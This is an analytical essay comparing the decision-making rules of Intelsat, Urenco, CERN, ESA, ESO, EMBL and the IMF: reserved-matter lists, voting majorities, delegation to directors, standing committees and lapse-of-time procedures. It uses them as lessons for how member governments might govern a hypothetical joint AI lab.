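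To pass a listed decision, COMSAT needed 73.5 percent of the votes, its own 61 plus 12.5 from other members. With Canada, Japan and Australia it had 69.5, so it still needed some of the Europeans, who could block the decision if they voted together. After 60 days the requirement fell to 69.5 percent, exactly what COMSAT and those three members had. The Europeans could therefore delay the first system for two months but not stop it. The other members could not pass a listed decision against COMSAT, because together they had only 39 percent.

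So the list mainly protected the smaller members from the largest, COMSAT, which also employed the manager's staff. But the gaps in the list favoured COMSAT. General standards for earth stations needed the wider majority, but the approval of a particular station did not, so in principle COMSAT's own votes were enough to decide whether a country's station could connect. A list for the example lab would serve a different purpose if its nine governments had equal votes and a director who belonged to none of them.

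The item on contracts, one of fourteen on the list, could alone produce a great many votes. Its $500,000 threshold came from a second agreement signed the same day, which the Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) reproduces. The threshold was 0.25% of the $200 million that the founders expected the system to cost. The same share of the example lab's yearly budget would be $50 million, less than two days of its spending on computing. COMSAT also had to consult the committee before inviting bids for contracts above the $500,000 threshold, and to follow the committee's conditions when inviting bids for any contract above $125,000. The number of votes a list would require each year is therefore a better basis for comparison than the number of items on it.

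COMSAT launched its first satellite in April 1965, less than eight months after the interim agreement. The list had little to do with that speed, because COMSAT had ordered the satellite before the governments signed, and the second agreement exempted existing contracts from the approval rules. A joint AI lab might start the same way. If a member brings in a company that is halfway through a training run, the other governments could never get to approve or reject the first model, which is perhaps the one that matters most to them.

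Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, later than the agreement's target of late 1967. Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Perhaps the margins gave the smaller members enough weight that COMSAT sought their agreement first, or perhaps those members had few alternatives because the United States was well ahead in the technology. The other members had accepted the arrangement temporarily, in return for a promise of new negotiations. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition that lasted until 1979.

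### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco enriches uranium, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, but the same machines can enrich it further for use in bombs. That makes Urenco a closer parallel than Intelsat to a lab whose models could be dangerous. The United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands founded it to develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates isotopes by weight. They signed a treaty at Almelo in 1970, available in English in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971). The treaty set up a Joint Committee of the three governments, in which each has one vote and every decision must be unanimous.

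Most of the committee's list concerns secrecy and the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee decides questions about safeguards (the checks that nobody diverts uranium to weapons), security classification, and any transfer of information, licences, equipment or materials outside the three countries. It approves the joint companies' founding documents and participants, any later change to either, and the sites of major plants. Its financial powers are narrower. It approves research programmes that the governments fund jointly and arranges royalties on patents. It also advises on agreements with other countries and interprets the treaty when the companies ask it to.

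The company decides nearly everything else, including how it runs its plants. According to Urenco's *Governance*, its board controls the company's affairs, executives handle daily management, and the Joint Committee has no part in day-to-day operations. Under the treaty, the committee may issue directives that bind the company, but only to carry out decisions on the listed matters. The example lab's founders could copy this clause, which makes clear that the company holds any powers the drafters did not foresee.

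One item, much looser than the rest, lets the committee decide on or recommend "appropriate measures" if technical or economic developments are likely to affect the business significantly. Such developments may be fairly rare with centrifuges, but an AI lab might see one every few months, so a council with the same wording in its list could take up almost any question it liked.

The founders also set one of the committee's powers to expire. Until the companies had built plants with a first 350 tonnes of yearly capacity (in separative work, the standard measure of enrichment), the committee had to approve any clause in their main contracts that might have major financial implications. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) reported that Urenco's capacity had reached 16.9 million separative work units, or 16,900 tonnes, by the end of 2012. That is about 48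 times the threshold, so nearly all of the company's growth took place without this control. The expiry suited a business whose main risk to the governments' money came early. At an AI lab, later models may well cost more and be more dangerous than the first, and a power that lapsed as the lab grew would then end too early.

Control over security procedures did not keep the technology secret. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs, which Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used in secret nuclear programmes. Requiring a committee's consent will not stop someone from stealing a model's weights either.

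### The attempted sale of 2013

The clearest test of the treaty list came when every owner of Urenco was ready to sell. The British government wanted to reduce its debt. The German utilities RWE and E.ON had long wanted to sell for business reasons, and Germany's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power made them more determined. The Dutch government had preferred to keep the ownership unchanged, but if the others sold, it was likely to become a minority shareholder among private owners, as its finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wrote in a letter quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*. In May 2013 it agreed to sell too, on condition that the sale protected nuclear safety, security of supply and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in URENCO* (2013).

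The treaty gave the Joint Committee a say over changes of ownership, so any one of the three governments could have stopped a sale. They disagreed about what should happen after a sale. The UK government gave an assurance in *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer* that the committee's supervision would continue. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the Dutch wanted considerably more, asking that the governments be able to override the shareholders on new enrichment contracts, radioactive waste, changes in company structure and the hiring of directors, and to dismiss directors who created security risks. The governments would also approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and could veto later share sales and take away a shareholder's vote.

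The other sellers and the possible buyers objected, telling Dutch officials that new owners would find the shares unattractive on such terms. This is useful evidence of what a long list of reserved matters costs because here, unusually, the list would have lowered a sale price. Buyers pay less for a company they can't run. A joint lab that hopes to attract private partners, as EFAI has done, might find that a long list deters them too.

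Hibbs and Rengifo thought the Dutch worry somewhat overdone. They thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because the governments, not the shareholders, protect it, and Urenco's private German owners had never challenged the governments' authority over secrets. The company did not change hands. The British and Dutch governments still own a third each, and the two German utilities share the remaining third. It is unclear whether the Dutch demands or something else stopped the sale.

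The episode does suggest one reason such a short list satisfied the Dutch for forty years. They had influence through their shares as well as a vote on the Joint Committee, and they asked for a longer list when they expected to give up the shares. The German government holds no shares and has relied on the treaty, which is some evidence that a short list can be enough by itself. In the example lab, the nine governments are the only owners. They could keep the list fairly short if their ownership lets them replace the director when they lose confidence in her.

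### A military request that the list did not cover

In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to help it produce fuel for military reactors. The Joint Committee has no explicit power to refuse centrifuges for a separate British military plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The treaty forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but this ban doesn't cover the weapons-grade uranium that fuels British submarines. The treaty also bars the three governments from using centrifuges commercially on their own, but that doesn't cover a military plant. The committee's power over exports applies only to transfers outside the three countries.

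The partners could still stop it through ETC, the separate company that now owns the centrifuge technology. Urenco and the French firm Orano each own half of ETC, and the Dutch, German and French governments could have their representatives there vote against supplying the plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials expects them not to do so. The Dutch government has told its parliament that Britain reserved the possibility of defence use when the three countries founded Urenco, and that the company is obliged to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement by July. The panel also points out that a vote inside a company is formally an internal matter, so the public may learn little about how the governments decide.

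If the Dutch account is right, the gap was deliberate, but the founders of an AI lab could easily leave the same one by accident. If a clause required consent only for sending weights "outside the member states", any member's defence ministry could get a copy without the others' consent. Item (b) of the invented clause covers anyone outside the lab, so the governments would have to vote on the ministry's request. Some members may prefer the gap, and it is better for them to have that argument before signing. Changing the Treaty of Almelo requires written acceptance from all three governments, so each can block an attempt to close a gap that suits it.

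### How AI differs from satellites and uranium

The governments in Intelsat and Urenco voted on matters that were easy to identify, because a launch happens on a particular day, a plant has a site, and an export crosses a border. Some steps in building an AI model, such as buying processors or publishing weights, are also easy to identify, but others, such as post-training and internal deployment, are not. If the governments reserve the right to vote on "major changes to a model", the staff will usually decide which changes are major.

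A delay is also more serious in AI. Sixty days is two thirds of the example lab's 90-day training run, but only roughly 3 percent of the about five years Intelsat took to reach global coverage. Intelsat's members also largely knew what a satellite would do before they paid for it, so when they voted on its type they were also deciding its purpose. A council that approves a training run has only forecasts of what the model will do.

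Secrecy is also harder for an AI lab than for Urenco. Urenco's plants are "black boxes", meaning that the company operates the centrifuges without access to most of the technology inside them. A lab that keeps its weights to itself does something similar. But someone who steals the weights needs only enough processors to run them, and can probably rent those, whereas using a stolen centrifuge design requires building and running thousands of precise machines, which takes years and is hard to hide.

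A member can also have power that the reserved-matters list doesn't cover. As Forethought notes, the American government had a monopoly on rockets that could launch Intelsat's satellites, so it could have stopped the system whatever the voting rules were. The United States leads in AI but depends on Taiwan to manufacture advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. In the example lab, a member that hosts the processors or controls the supply of new ones could hold up a training run without a vote. The founding agreement can partly address this by requiring the host country to keep the processors running unless the council decides otherwise, but the other eight governments would struggle to enforce this promise if the host's security services opposed it.

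## What the council and the director-general decide at CERN, ESA, ESO and EMBL

Urenco's three governments listed the matters they would decide and left everything else to the company. CERN's convention instead lists the council's powers and then adds any others "necessary for the purposes of this Convention", so the governments decide any question the drafters didn't foresee. If the example lab's founders had copied this clause and forgotten to mention training runs, the director would have to wait for the council to decide on them, unless it had already delegated the decision to her.

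Three other European organizations have a similar structure. The European Space Agency (ESA) builds satellites and rockets, the European Southern Observatory (ESO) runs telescopes in Chile, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) has its main site in Heidelberg. On paper, the member governments kept many scientific decisions for themselves, though the organizations' admirers often credit them with paying the bills and leaving the science to scientists.

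### Seven kinds of decision

The table compares the founding conventions of CERN, ESA and ESO. The CERN text is the amended version published in the Dutch treaty journal Tractatenblad as *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernfysisch onderzoek* (1969). The ESA convention dates from 1975 and appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1983). The ESO convention dates from 1962 and appears in ESO's *Basic Texts* (2012).

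| Decision | CERN | ESA | ESO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Council, simple majority | Council, simple majority | Council, simple majority |
| New programmes | Council, two-thirds of all members | Council, majority of all members | Council, two-thirds of all members |
| Changes to a programme | Council, two-thirds of all members | Science and basic work: council, two-thirds of all members. New phases of optional programmes: two-thirds of participants, paying two-thirds of the cost | Original programme: amendment of the convention, with every member's consent |
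| Annual budget | Council, two-thirds of members voting | General budget: two-thirds of all members. Programme budgets: two-thirds of participants | Council, two-thirds of all members |
| Senior appointments | Council, two-thirds of all members, on the director-general's recommendation | Council, two-thirds of all members, on the director general's recommendation | Director, with the council's approval |
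| Other staff | Council, which may delegate | Director general, on the council's authority | Director |
| Outside agreements | Council, two-thirds of all members | Council, unanimous | Headquarters agreements: council, simple majority |

All three councils appoint the director by two-thirds of all members and can dismiss the director by the same majority.

A simple majority counts only the governments that attend and vote. If a nine-member council used CERN's quorum, which is a bare majority of members, five governments could meet and three of them could decide a policy question. A two-thirds majority of all members would require six votes regardless of attendance, so staying away would have the same effect as voting no.

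EMBL's founders signed their agreement at CERN in May 1973 and modelled it on the CERN convention, according to Europhysics News' *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1973). EMBL has the same two organs as CERN, a council and a director-general, but its rule on outside partners is stricter. The agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1974), requires a unanimous vote of the members present and voting for formal cooperation with other states and organizations. A government that dislikes a proposed partner but doesn't want a quarrel can therefore stay away and let the others decide. This isn't possible at ESA, which requires the agreement of every member that has a vote.

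### How CERN's council loosened its hold

Article V of the CERN convention puts the council in charge of policy in "scientific, technical and administrative matters". The council also approves programmes and decides the staff establishment, meaning the number and kinds of posts. The original 1953 text, in the UK Treaty Series' *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), also had the council approve "detailed schemes of research", which could have let governments vote on particular lines of experiment. That text had no clause for delegating general authority to the director.

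Amendments that took effect in 1971 changed both. The council now approves whole programmes. When it approves a new programme, it must define it, including the administrative and financial provisions for running it. Any later change to the definition again needs two-thirds of all members. The staff's freedom therefore depends mostly on how specific the definition is. Suppose the example lab's council defined a programme as "general-purpose models, trained with no more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a run". The director could start next week's run without asking anyone if it stayed under the limit. If the definition instead named one model and listed its intended uses, she would need six votes to add programming to the list.

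Article VI makes the director-general CERN's chief executive and legal representative, and gives the office few other powers. The council may delegate authority over "other matters" to the director-general by a vote of two-thirds of all its members. Before the amendments, the director-general could accept gifts to CERN subject to any directions from the council, but may now accept them only within the authority the council has delegated.

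CERN's council also holds the power to hire staff, and on a literal reading two-thirds of the member governments must approve each appointment. The council may delegate this power, however, and has done so for nearly all staff. Under staff rules that CERN quoted in a 2009 paper, it appoints only the director-general, the other members of the directorate and the heads of department. CERN's *Our Governance* lists about twenty such people in 2026. CERN had about 3,200 employees in 2017, according to Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, a presentation from its legal service, so the governments vote on well under 1 percent of posts.

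### ESA's compulsory and optional work

ESA's convention gives its director general two powers that CERN's convention doesn't spell out. The director general must take "all measures necessary" to manage the agency and carry out its programmes, within the council's directives, and may propose new programmes.

Every ESA member takes part in a scientific programme and in basic work such as studies of future projects. A majority of all members can approve these activities, but changing that decision takes two-thirds. With nine members, starting a project takes five votes and altering it takes six, so a project that wins narrowly survives if one of its supporters later changes sides. The example lab could use this rule to protect its staff from a council that might otherwise reverse itself every 90 days, but the rule would also prevent five of the nine governments from reversing the approval of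 a model they had come to fear.

ESA's convention requires the council to delegate decisions about the scientific programme to a Science Programme Committee, though the council keeps control of the money. National delegates sit on this committee, as on ESA's other boards. The only delegation that ESA's founders made compulsory is therefore from one group of government representatives to another, not to the director general.

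ESA's other programmes, which include rockets and many satellites, are optional. Once a majority of members has accepted such a programme, every member government takes part unless it formally declares within three months that it isn't interested. The participants then agree on phases, a timetable, a rough cost and a first binding commitment. A new phase needs the votes of two-thirds of the participants, together paying at least two-thirds of the contributions. If the vote fails, those who want to continue may arrange to do so without the others.

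Phases of this kind would suit an AI lab quite well, since its governments could commit to trial models first and vote on the large training run after seeing the results. Opting out of programmes would work less well. A government that stays out of a satellite programme loses little beyond the satellite itself. But if the two governments that worry about a model's hacking skill declined to pay for it, their networks would be as exposed as before, and they would lose their vote on questions that concern only that programme.

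Another ESA clause would cause trouble if a lab copied it. The convention obliges ESA to supply the products developed under a programme to any member that helped fund it and asks for them for its own purposes and at its own expense. The council votes only on the practical arrangements. If a court or arbitrator counted a model's weights as a product, each government that had helped fund the model could demand a copy. ESA works for "exclusively peaceful purposes", which might be a reason to refuse a defence ministry, but governments could dispute whether defending a network is peaceful.

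ESA is more careful about sending technology outside its member states. According to ESA, the council adopts general rules by a two-thirds majority of all members, and the Industrial Policy Committee, made up of national delegates, authorizes transfers. The lab's council could handle outside access to weights the same way, debating the rule once and leaving each request to a committee.

### ESO's list of telescopes

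ESO's director answers "to the Council alone", is responsible for general management, and hires and dismisses staff. The council decides which posts exist, adopts the personnel rules and approves senior recruits. The treaty therefore gives ESO's director a power over ordinary hiring that CERN's director-general has only because the council delegated it.

ESO's founders chose the first instruments themselves and wrote their sizes into the convention. The observatory was to have a telescope about 3 metres across, a wide-field telescope of about 1.2 metres, up to three smaller telescopes and an instrument for measuring the positions of stars. Anything more would be a supplementary programme, which needs approval from two-thirds of all members. A government that doesn't approve the programme doesn't have to pay for it.

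That clause has mattered more than the list. The main telescope began work in 1976. In 1987 the council approved the Very Large Telescope, which has four 8.2-metre mirrors, and by 2012 it had approved another telescope with a 39.3-metre mirror. If the founders had provided only for what was on their list, each of these steps would have required an amendment accepted by every member. The list took about 25 years to become badly out of date, while a list of AI models in a founding agreement might last only one or two years.

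### What a director keeps when the council turns against her

A director's powers are safest when they are written into the founding treaty. At CERN, ESA and ESO, every member must accept an amendment to the main convention, so a single government can stop the others from changing those powers. The protected powers include general management at ESO and authority over the agency's sites at ESA. At CERN, the council appoints staff "on the recommendation of" the director-general, so the governments can refuse a candidate but can't appoint anyone the director-general hasn't proposed. The treaties also forbid individual governments from instructing the director or staff.

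The CERN council can take back powers it has delegated to the director-general. The CERN convention requires the votes of two-thirds of all members to delegate a power but sets no majority for withdrawing one. Decisions without a stated majority need only a simple majority of those voting, so that could arguably be enough to withdraw a power. A director-general who disagreed could argue that undoing a decision should take the same majority as making it. The drafters of a lab's founding agreement could avoid this dispute by stating the majority needed for withdrawal, or by making each delegation expire after two years unless the council renews it.

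The councils can also get around the director general's protected powers. ESA's council can issue directives on how the director general manages, and all three councils can refuse to authorize posts. Each council may also dismiss the director by a two-thirds majority, leave the post vacant and choose an acting head whose powers it decides. In a lab like the example, the treaty powers therefore protect a director only while at least four of the nine governments want to keep her.

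### Questions closed to both sides

The founders settled some of the most contentious decisions by treaty, leaving them to neither the council nor the director-general. Under its convention, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Every member state must agree to amend these rules, so neither the director-general nor a majority of the council can start a weapons project.

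This makes the rest of CERN's work easier to delegate, because governments need not fear that a technical decision in Geneva will give a neighbour a weapon or secret knowledge. An AI lab would find it harder to adopt both clauses. A duty to make results generally available might oblige it to publish the weights of a dangerous model. If the founders instead required secrecy, researchers in the member states might reasonably ask what they were paying for. The founders could write separate rules for papers and weights, but they would have to do so before knowing what the models could do, and any mistake in the treaty would be slow to correct.

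### CERN's second laboratory, 1967 to 1971

CERN found out how slow this process was when it planned a much larger accelerator. The 1953 convention provided for one laboratory in Geneva, under one director, with a main machine that would accelerate particles to energies above 10 gigaelectronvolts. The new project didn't fit that convention because it called for a separate laboratory, with a machine of about 300 gigaelectronvolts.

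The members had to receive any proposed amendment at least three months before the council discussed it. The council met in Geneva on 13 and 14 December 1967 and recommended the amendments to the member states, according to CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Every member then had to accept them in writing, and they took effect on 17 January 1971, thirty days after the last acceptance arrived. That was 37 months after the council's recommendation, enough time for the example lab's council to meet a dozen times.

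Even then CERN did not have permission to build. The amended convention named the 300-gigaelectronvolt laboratory as a possible programme, but the council still had to approve and define it by a two-thirds majority of all members. The council did so in February 1971. By then the plan had changed, and CERN built the machine beside its existing laboratory.

Legal procedure took up only part of the three years, since governments were also arguing about money and sites. The amendment needed the approval of every government, while the programme needed only two-thirds of them. Once the amended convention was in force, the council could approve later accelerators without asking governments to amend it again, and it approved the Large Hadron Collider this way in December 1994.

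### A proposal under the present rules

A plan for CERN's next collider would follow the rules of procedure that CERN adopted in June 2023 (CERN, 2023). The management writes the proposal, the Scientific Policy Committee judges its scientific merit, and the Finance Committee considers the finances. If a proposal needs the Finance Committee's support and doesn't get it, the council discusses it and sends it back. After a second refusal the council may vote anyway, so the committee can only delay a collider.

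The council sets the dates of its ordinary sessions about two years ahead where possible. Its president prepares the agenda with the director-general and sends it out at least 21 days before the session, and the papers follow at least 14 days before. A government that wants to change the proposal must submit its wording 48 hours before the session and find another government to second it. The council votes on the amendments first and then on the whole proposal, which needs the votes of two-thirds of all members to pass. The minutes record how each government voted, unless two of them have asked for a secret ballot.

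The director-general has no vote but has influence through these preparations. According to Favre, the director-general prepares the council's proposals in every domain, scientific, technical and administrative, and also serves as the council's secretary. A government can ask for a paper of its own, but only by sending a detailed written request a month before the session. So governments are usually choosing whether to accept something management has designed. Laster's maxim in the Moelis case, that whoever reviews also decides, applies less well where the reviewers seldom have the staff to design an alternative.

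The rules also let the council decide before its next ordinary session. In exceptional circumstances, the president or any five member states can call an extraordinary session, normally with ten days' notice. With the invented numbers from the model of delegation, a ten-day wait gives a loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, compared with 5.5 for the usual 45-day wait and 4 for leaving the decision to the director. A rushed review would probably leave the governments knowing less, but an extraordinary session would still do better than delegation as long as the remaining variance stayed below 3.

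At ESO, the president must convene the council within 30 days if just two governments request it. This rule would suit the example lab's two worried governments, which would need three more to join them under CERN's rule. But a meeting wouldn't help them much if the director could start the run before it took place.

### Whether the scientists are left alone

The conventions suggest that the governments Hoos and Irgens admire for being trusting kept considerable control. CERN's council sets scientific policy, ESO's approves the observatory's internal rules, and ESA's adopts the agency's annual work plans. At CERN, the governments even reserved the right to appoint every member of staff.

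CERN's practice fits the claim better. The council has handed over almost all of the hiring, and the director-general writes the proposals. The amendment that replaced "detailed schemes of research" with "programmes" also supports the claim, although the council gained a definition to enforce when it gave up the details. Apart from the amendment, these steps were council decisions that a later council could reverse, so the scientists' autonomy depends partly on governments continuing to choose not to interfere.

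Scientists also sit on the councils, which blurs the division between governments and scientists. At CERN, one of each state's two delegates represents its government's administration and the other represents national scientific interests. ESO's convention requires at least one of each state's two delegates to be an astronomer. Each pair shares a single vote, so a ministry and its country's researchers have to settle their differences, or at least hide them, before the council meets. An AI lab could copy this arrangement, though many of the people qualified to be the scientific delegate would work for companies that compete with the lab.

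Voting rules are a poor guide to how much governments interfere. Most decisions of CERN's council need only a simple majority, but the council tries to get as close to unanimity as possible, and for some decisions it requires that no member object. A government that would lose a vote can still win changes beforehand, in talks that the minutes barely record. In a council with this habit, the example lab's two worried governments would have more influence than the two-thirds rule suggests, and the director would have more people to persuade.

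CERN's council can also delegate with some confidence because an accelerator mostly does what it was defined to do. The physicists may or may not find a new particle, but the machine won't turn out to have abilities the governments never discussed. A council that approved "a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP" would have settled the size and most of the cost, but not what the model could do, which is what the two governments wanted to talk about.

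## Executive boards and standing committees between council and management

ESA's published rules of procedure require its council to meet at least twice a year, and the council's papers go out two weeks before each meeting. Contracts, staff disputes and technical setbacks come up every week, so someone has to deal with them between meetings. Governments have good reason to want a body of their own that can do this quickly, rather than leaving it all to the director general, because in the model of delegation a committee that met within days did better than either the director or the full council.

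A standing committee is a smaller or more specialized body that works for the council between its meetings. Some committees only advise, while others make decisions the council has delegated to them. The member governments of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, go further by keeping a board of full-time representatives at its headquarters.

### Committees that advise and committees that decide

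CERN's Finance Committee consists of officials from the member states' administrations and deals with contributions, the budget and spending, according to CERN. The committee can only delay a proposal, but its advice matters because the same governments vote in the council. A finance ministry that has objected twice in committee will probably want its country's delegates to vote no. The committee's chair also attends the council's closed meetings and belongs to the small group that helps the president prepare each session.

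The Finance Committee also has a part in pay disputes. Under CERN's rules, if the council rejects a proposal on employment conditions and then the amended version, the matter goes to a group of three government representatives, three managers and three staff representatives. The group's recommendation goes to the council through the committee.

ESA has both advisory committees and committees that can make decisions. Its Administrative and Finance Committee only makes recommendations, while its Industrial Policy Committee approves the contract proposals submitted to it without a further council vote. Governments care about these contracts because each wants its own firms to get a fair share of the work. ESA also has a programme board for each main field, such as rockets, navigation or earth observation. The boards follow the work and report to the council, which has given some boards more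 decision-making power than others.

ESA's council sets up such bodies by a two-thirds majority of all members and must specify the cases in which they may decide. Its rules also partly settle what majority is needed to withdraw a delegated power, which CERN's convention leaves open. For twelve months after any council decision, reopening it requires the same majority as the original decision. If the example lab copied these rules, six of the nine governments could give a committee the power to approve training runs, and reconsidering that decision within the first year would also take six.

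Advice can turn into instruction if the advisers are important enough. The IMF's ministerial committee has 24 members, mostly finance ministers and heads of central banks, who meet twice a year and never vote. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office noted in 2008 that the committee's statements have no legal force, but the staff and the resident board treat them as guidelines for the next few months' work. Creating an advisory committee takes a simple majority of votes, while creating a ministerial council with power to decide takes 85 percent, which its supporters have never won. Mountford, in *Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, argues that an advisory committee that decides in practice therefore gets round the founding agreement. An AI lab's founders should expect any "advisory" committee of ministers to end up deciding in practice too, because few directors will ignore advice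 from people who can dismiss them.

### The Fund's resident board

The International Monetary Fund has 191 member countries. Each is represented on its highest body, the Board of Governors, usually by its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The governors meet once a year. At their first annual meeting, in 1946, they delegated very broad powers to an Executive Board, which the founding agreement requires to "function in continuous session" at headquarters in Washington.

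The Executive Board had 12 directors in 1946 and has had 24 since 1992. The Fund pays them, and they work there full time. They decide on every loan, approve nearly all policies and discuss the Fund's regular reviews of its members' economies. In 2005 they spent 462 hours in meetings, about nine hours a week. The managing director, who is the Fund's chief executive, chairs the meetings and can vote only to break a tie.

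A country's votes in the International Monetary Fund depend mainly on the size of its economy. The largest members have a director each, and the others form groups that share one. A director who represents a group must cast all the group's votes the same way, even if its members disagree. In 2008 one director represented 24 African countries that together held 1.41 percent of the votes. Directors seldom vote formally. They look for a consensus, and the Fund's secretary keeps an informal count of how a vote would go.

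A lab with nine member governments wouldn't need shared board seats. Each government could send one director to live near the lab, and the nine directors could meet at a day's notice to discuss a training run planned for the following week.

### Keynes and White on part-time directors

At the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which designed the IMF, the founders disagreed about whether its directors should live in Washington. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury proposed full-time, resident directors, while the British economist John Maynard Keynes wanted more senior people who would come only a few times a year. The founding agreement adopted White's proposal, and he became the first American director in 1946, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024).

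The argument resumed in March 1946 at Savannah, Georgia, where the governors held their inaugural meeting and had to settle the directors' duties and pay. In a speech there, Keynes imagined a wicked fairy cursing the Fund and the World Bank to "grow up politicians", so that they decided nothing on its merits. *80 Years Since the Inaugural IMF Meeting* (Jonas, 2026) retells the speech. Keynes did not mention full-time directors in it, but his fear applies well to them, because a national representative with no other job has plenty of time to look for his government's interest in a technical question.

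The Americans had reason to fear that the staff would control the Fund, because it had formal authority over members' exchange rates and the United States was its largest contributor. Directors who visited a few times a year would have had to leave many decisions to the managing director. The Independent Evaluation Office later judged that a hands-on board was probably necessary in the early years, partly because directors could not easily consult their capitals and so had to be experts whom their governments trusted.

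Keynes's arrangement is still allowed under the IMF's *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*, which let a director serve part time for a proportionate share of the salary, although in practice directors serve full time. A ministry can now send instructions within minutes, so governments have less need of a director with independent judgement and can send someone more junior. A lab's resident directors might likewise spend much of their time forwarding papers to their ministries and waiting for replies, in which case they would offer little more than video calls with the ministries would.

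### Deciding without a meeting

Governments can also save time by voting in writing instead of meeting, with each member sending in a yes or no by a deadline. The Fund's governors use this procedure to elect directors and set their pay. In September 2021 they were asked to vote this way on the Fund's accounts and budgets, and only votes that reached headquarters by 6 p.m. on the closing day would count, according to the IMF's *Official Business of the Fund* (2021). CERN's council has no such procedure, since a state must have a delegate at the session to vote and can't appoint a proxy. In an extreme emergency, though, its president can waive the ten days' notice for an extraordinary session and hold it remotely.

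A written vote fails if too few members answer. Under a silence procedure, members who don't object by the deadline count as having agreed. The Fund's version is called lapse of time. The secretary circulates a proposed decision with a deadline, and it takes effect unless a director asks for a meeting. The deadlines are short:

| Proposal in 2022 | Sent | Deadline to ask for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
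| Draft report on election rules, to a committee of the board | 15 June | 21 June, noon |
| The same report, to the full board | 22 June | 28 June, noon |
| Holding certain meetings online or partly online | 28 June | 30 June, 5:30 p.m. |

If nobody objected, the IMF's election report passed through a committee and the Executive Board in 13 days without either body meeting. The dates come from three 2022 IMF board papers: *Committee on the Rules for the 2022 Regular Election of Executive Directors*, *Rules for the 2022 Regular Election of Executive Directors* and *Proposal to Hold Particular Meetings of the Executive Board*.

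The IMF limits what its executive board can decide without a discussion. Under *Lapse of Time Procedures for Article IV Consultations*, a regular review of a member's economy qualifies only if it raises no acute risks or general policy questions, the country's policies are unlikely to affect its region or the world much, and no loan is under discussion. The director who represents the country must agree, and the board can't skip the discussion for the same country twice in a row. Any director may object until two business days before the lapse-of-time period ends, without announcing a reason, so the proposal must name a date already reserved for a meeting.

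A lab could usefully copy the reserved date, so that an objection delays a decision by a known number of days instead of blocking it. A worried government could then ask for a discussion without seeming to veto the proposal. But the procedure saves time only if objections are rare. If each of the Fund's 24 directors independently objected to one proposal in a hundred, about 79 percent of proposals would pass without a meeting (0.99²⁴), but only 29 percent would if each director objected to one in twenty.

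Silence may also mean that nobody has read the paper. Suppose the example lab's director circulates a proposed training run with a six-day deadline. With the earlier numbers, the loss is 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6 if the governments study the proposal properly. If none of them opens it, she gets the run she wanted six days late, and the loss is 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. When they study a share p of her proposals, the average loss is

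4.6 − 3p,

so the procedure is better than leaving the decision to her, at a loss of 4, only if they study more than one proposal in five. (This ignores the extra wait when someone objects.) A lab could require a few governments to confirm that their experts have read the paper before silence counts as consent.

The Fund used lapse of time for about 120 to 165 items a year from 2010 to 2017, according to charts in *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams, 2018), which updated the 2008 evaluation. The charts do not show what share of all board decisions these items made up. Use fell by more than 7 percent over the period, although it rose for items about individual countries. Directors from smaller countries have complained about this because the board is more likely to skip discussing their economies than large ones.

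### What a resident board costs and what it adds

The Fund's board cost $59 million in 2007, not counting the department that serves as its secretariat. Between 1998 and 2006 it took 5.9 to 6.4 percent of the Fund's administrative budget, compared with 3 percent at the World Bank, 4 percent at the Inter-American Development Bank and 6.5 percent at the Asian Development Bank. Kim and colleagues found that the Fund board's share was still around 6 percent a decade later.

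That percentage is a poor guide for an AI lab, which spends most of its money on computing. At the Fund's 2007 prices, nine directors' offices would cost about $22 million a year, less than the example lab spends on computing in one day. Even if salaries have doubled since then, cost is a weak argument against a resident board.

In 2008 the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office reported that the Fund's board spent about half of its nearly 400 hours a year on individual countries, mostly on the regular reviews. Only 20 percent of board members thought the board added significant value to those reviews, and about as many thought it added nothing or did harm. Among staff, 40 percent thought it added nothing or did harm, though they may not be the fairest judges of the people who oversee them. On average, four of the 24 directors attended a review in person, and the rest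 sent deputies or advisers. Directors also submitted more than 4,000 written statements a year, many of which repeated the staff's papers.

More than three quarters of board members said they did too little to assess management's performance. The board had nine standing committees, one of which had not met since 1958, but none oversaw financial management or personnel policy. Chelsky (2008), in *The Role and Evolution of Executive Board Standing Committees*, reported considerable dissatisfaction with the committees despite numerous attempts to improve them. The full board often repeated their discussions, and in 2018 every director's office could still attend every committee. Committees that work this way increase the number of meetings. The evaluators recommended that the board supervise more, manage less, and delegate more to its committees and perhaps to management.

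The directors whom Kim and colleagues interviewed in 2018 disagreed, and unanimously wanted to stay involved in daily decisions. They argued that a board can check whether management follows its strategy only by taking part in the cases where management applies it. They added that for some countries a board meeting is the only international forum that discusses their economic problems. Mountford also defends the board, because it acts as a political counterweight to the technical staff and makes sure proposals have broad support among the members.

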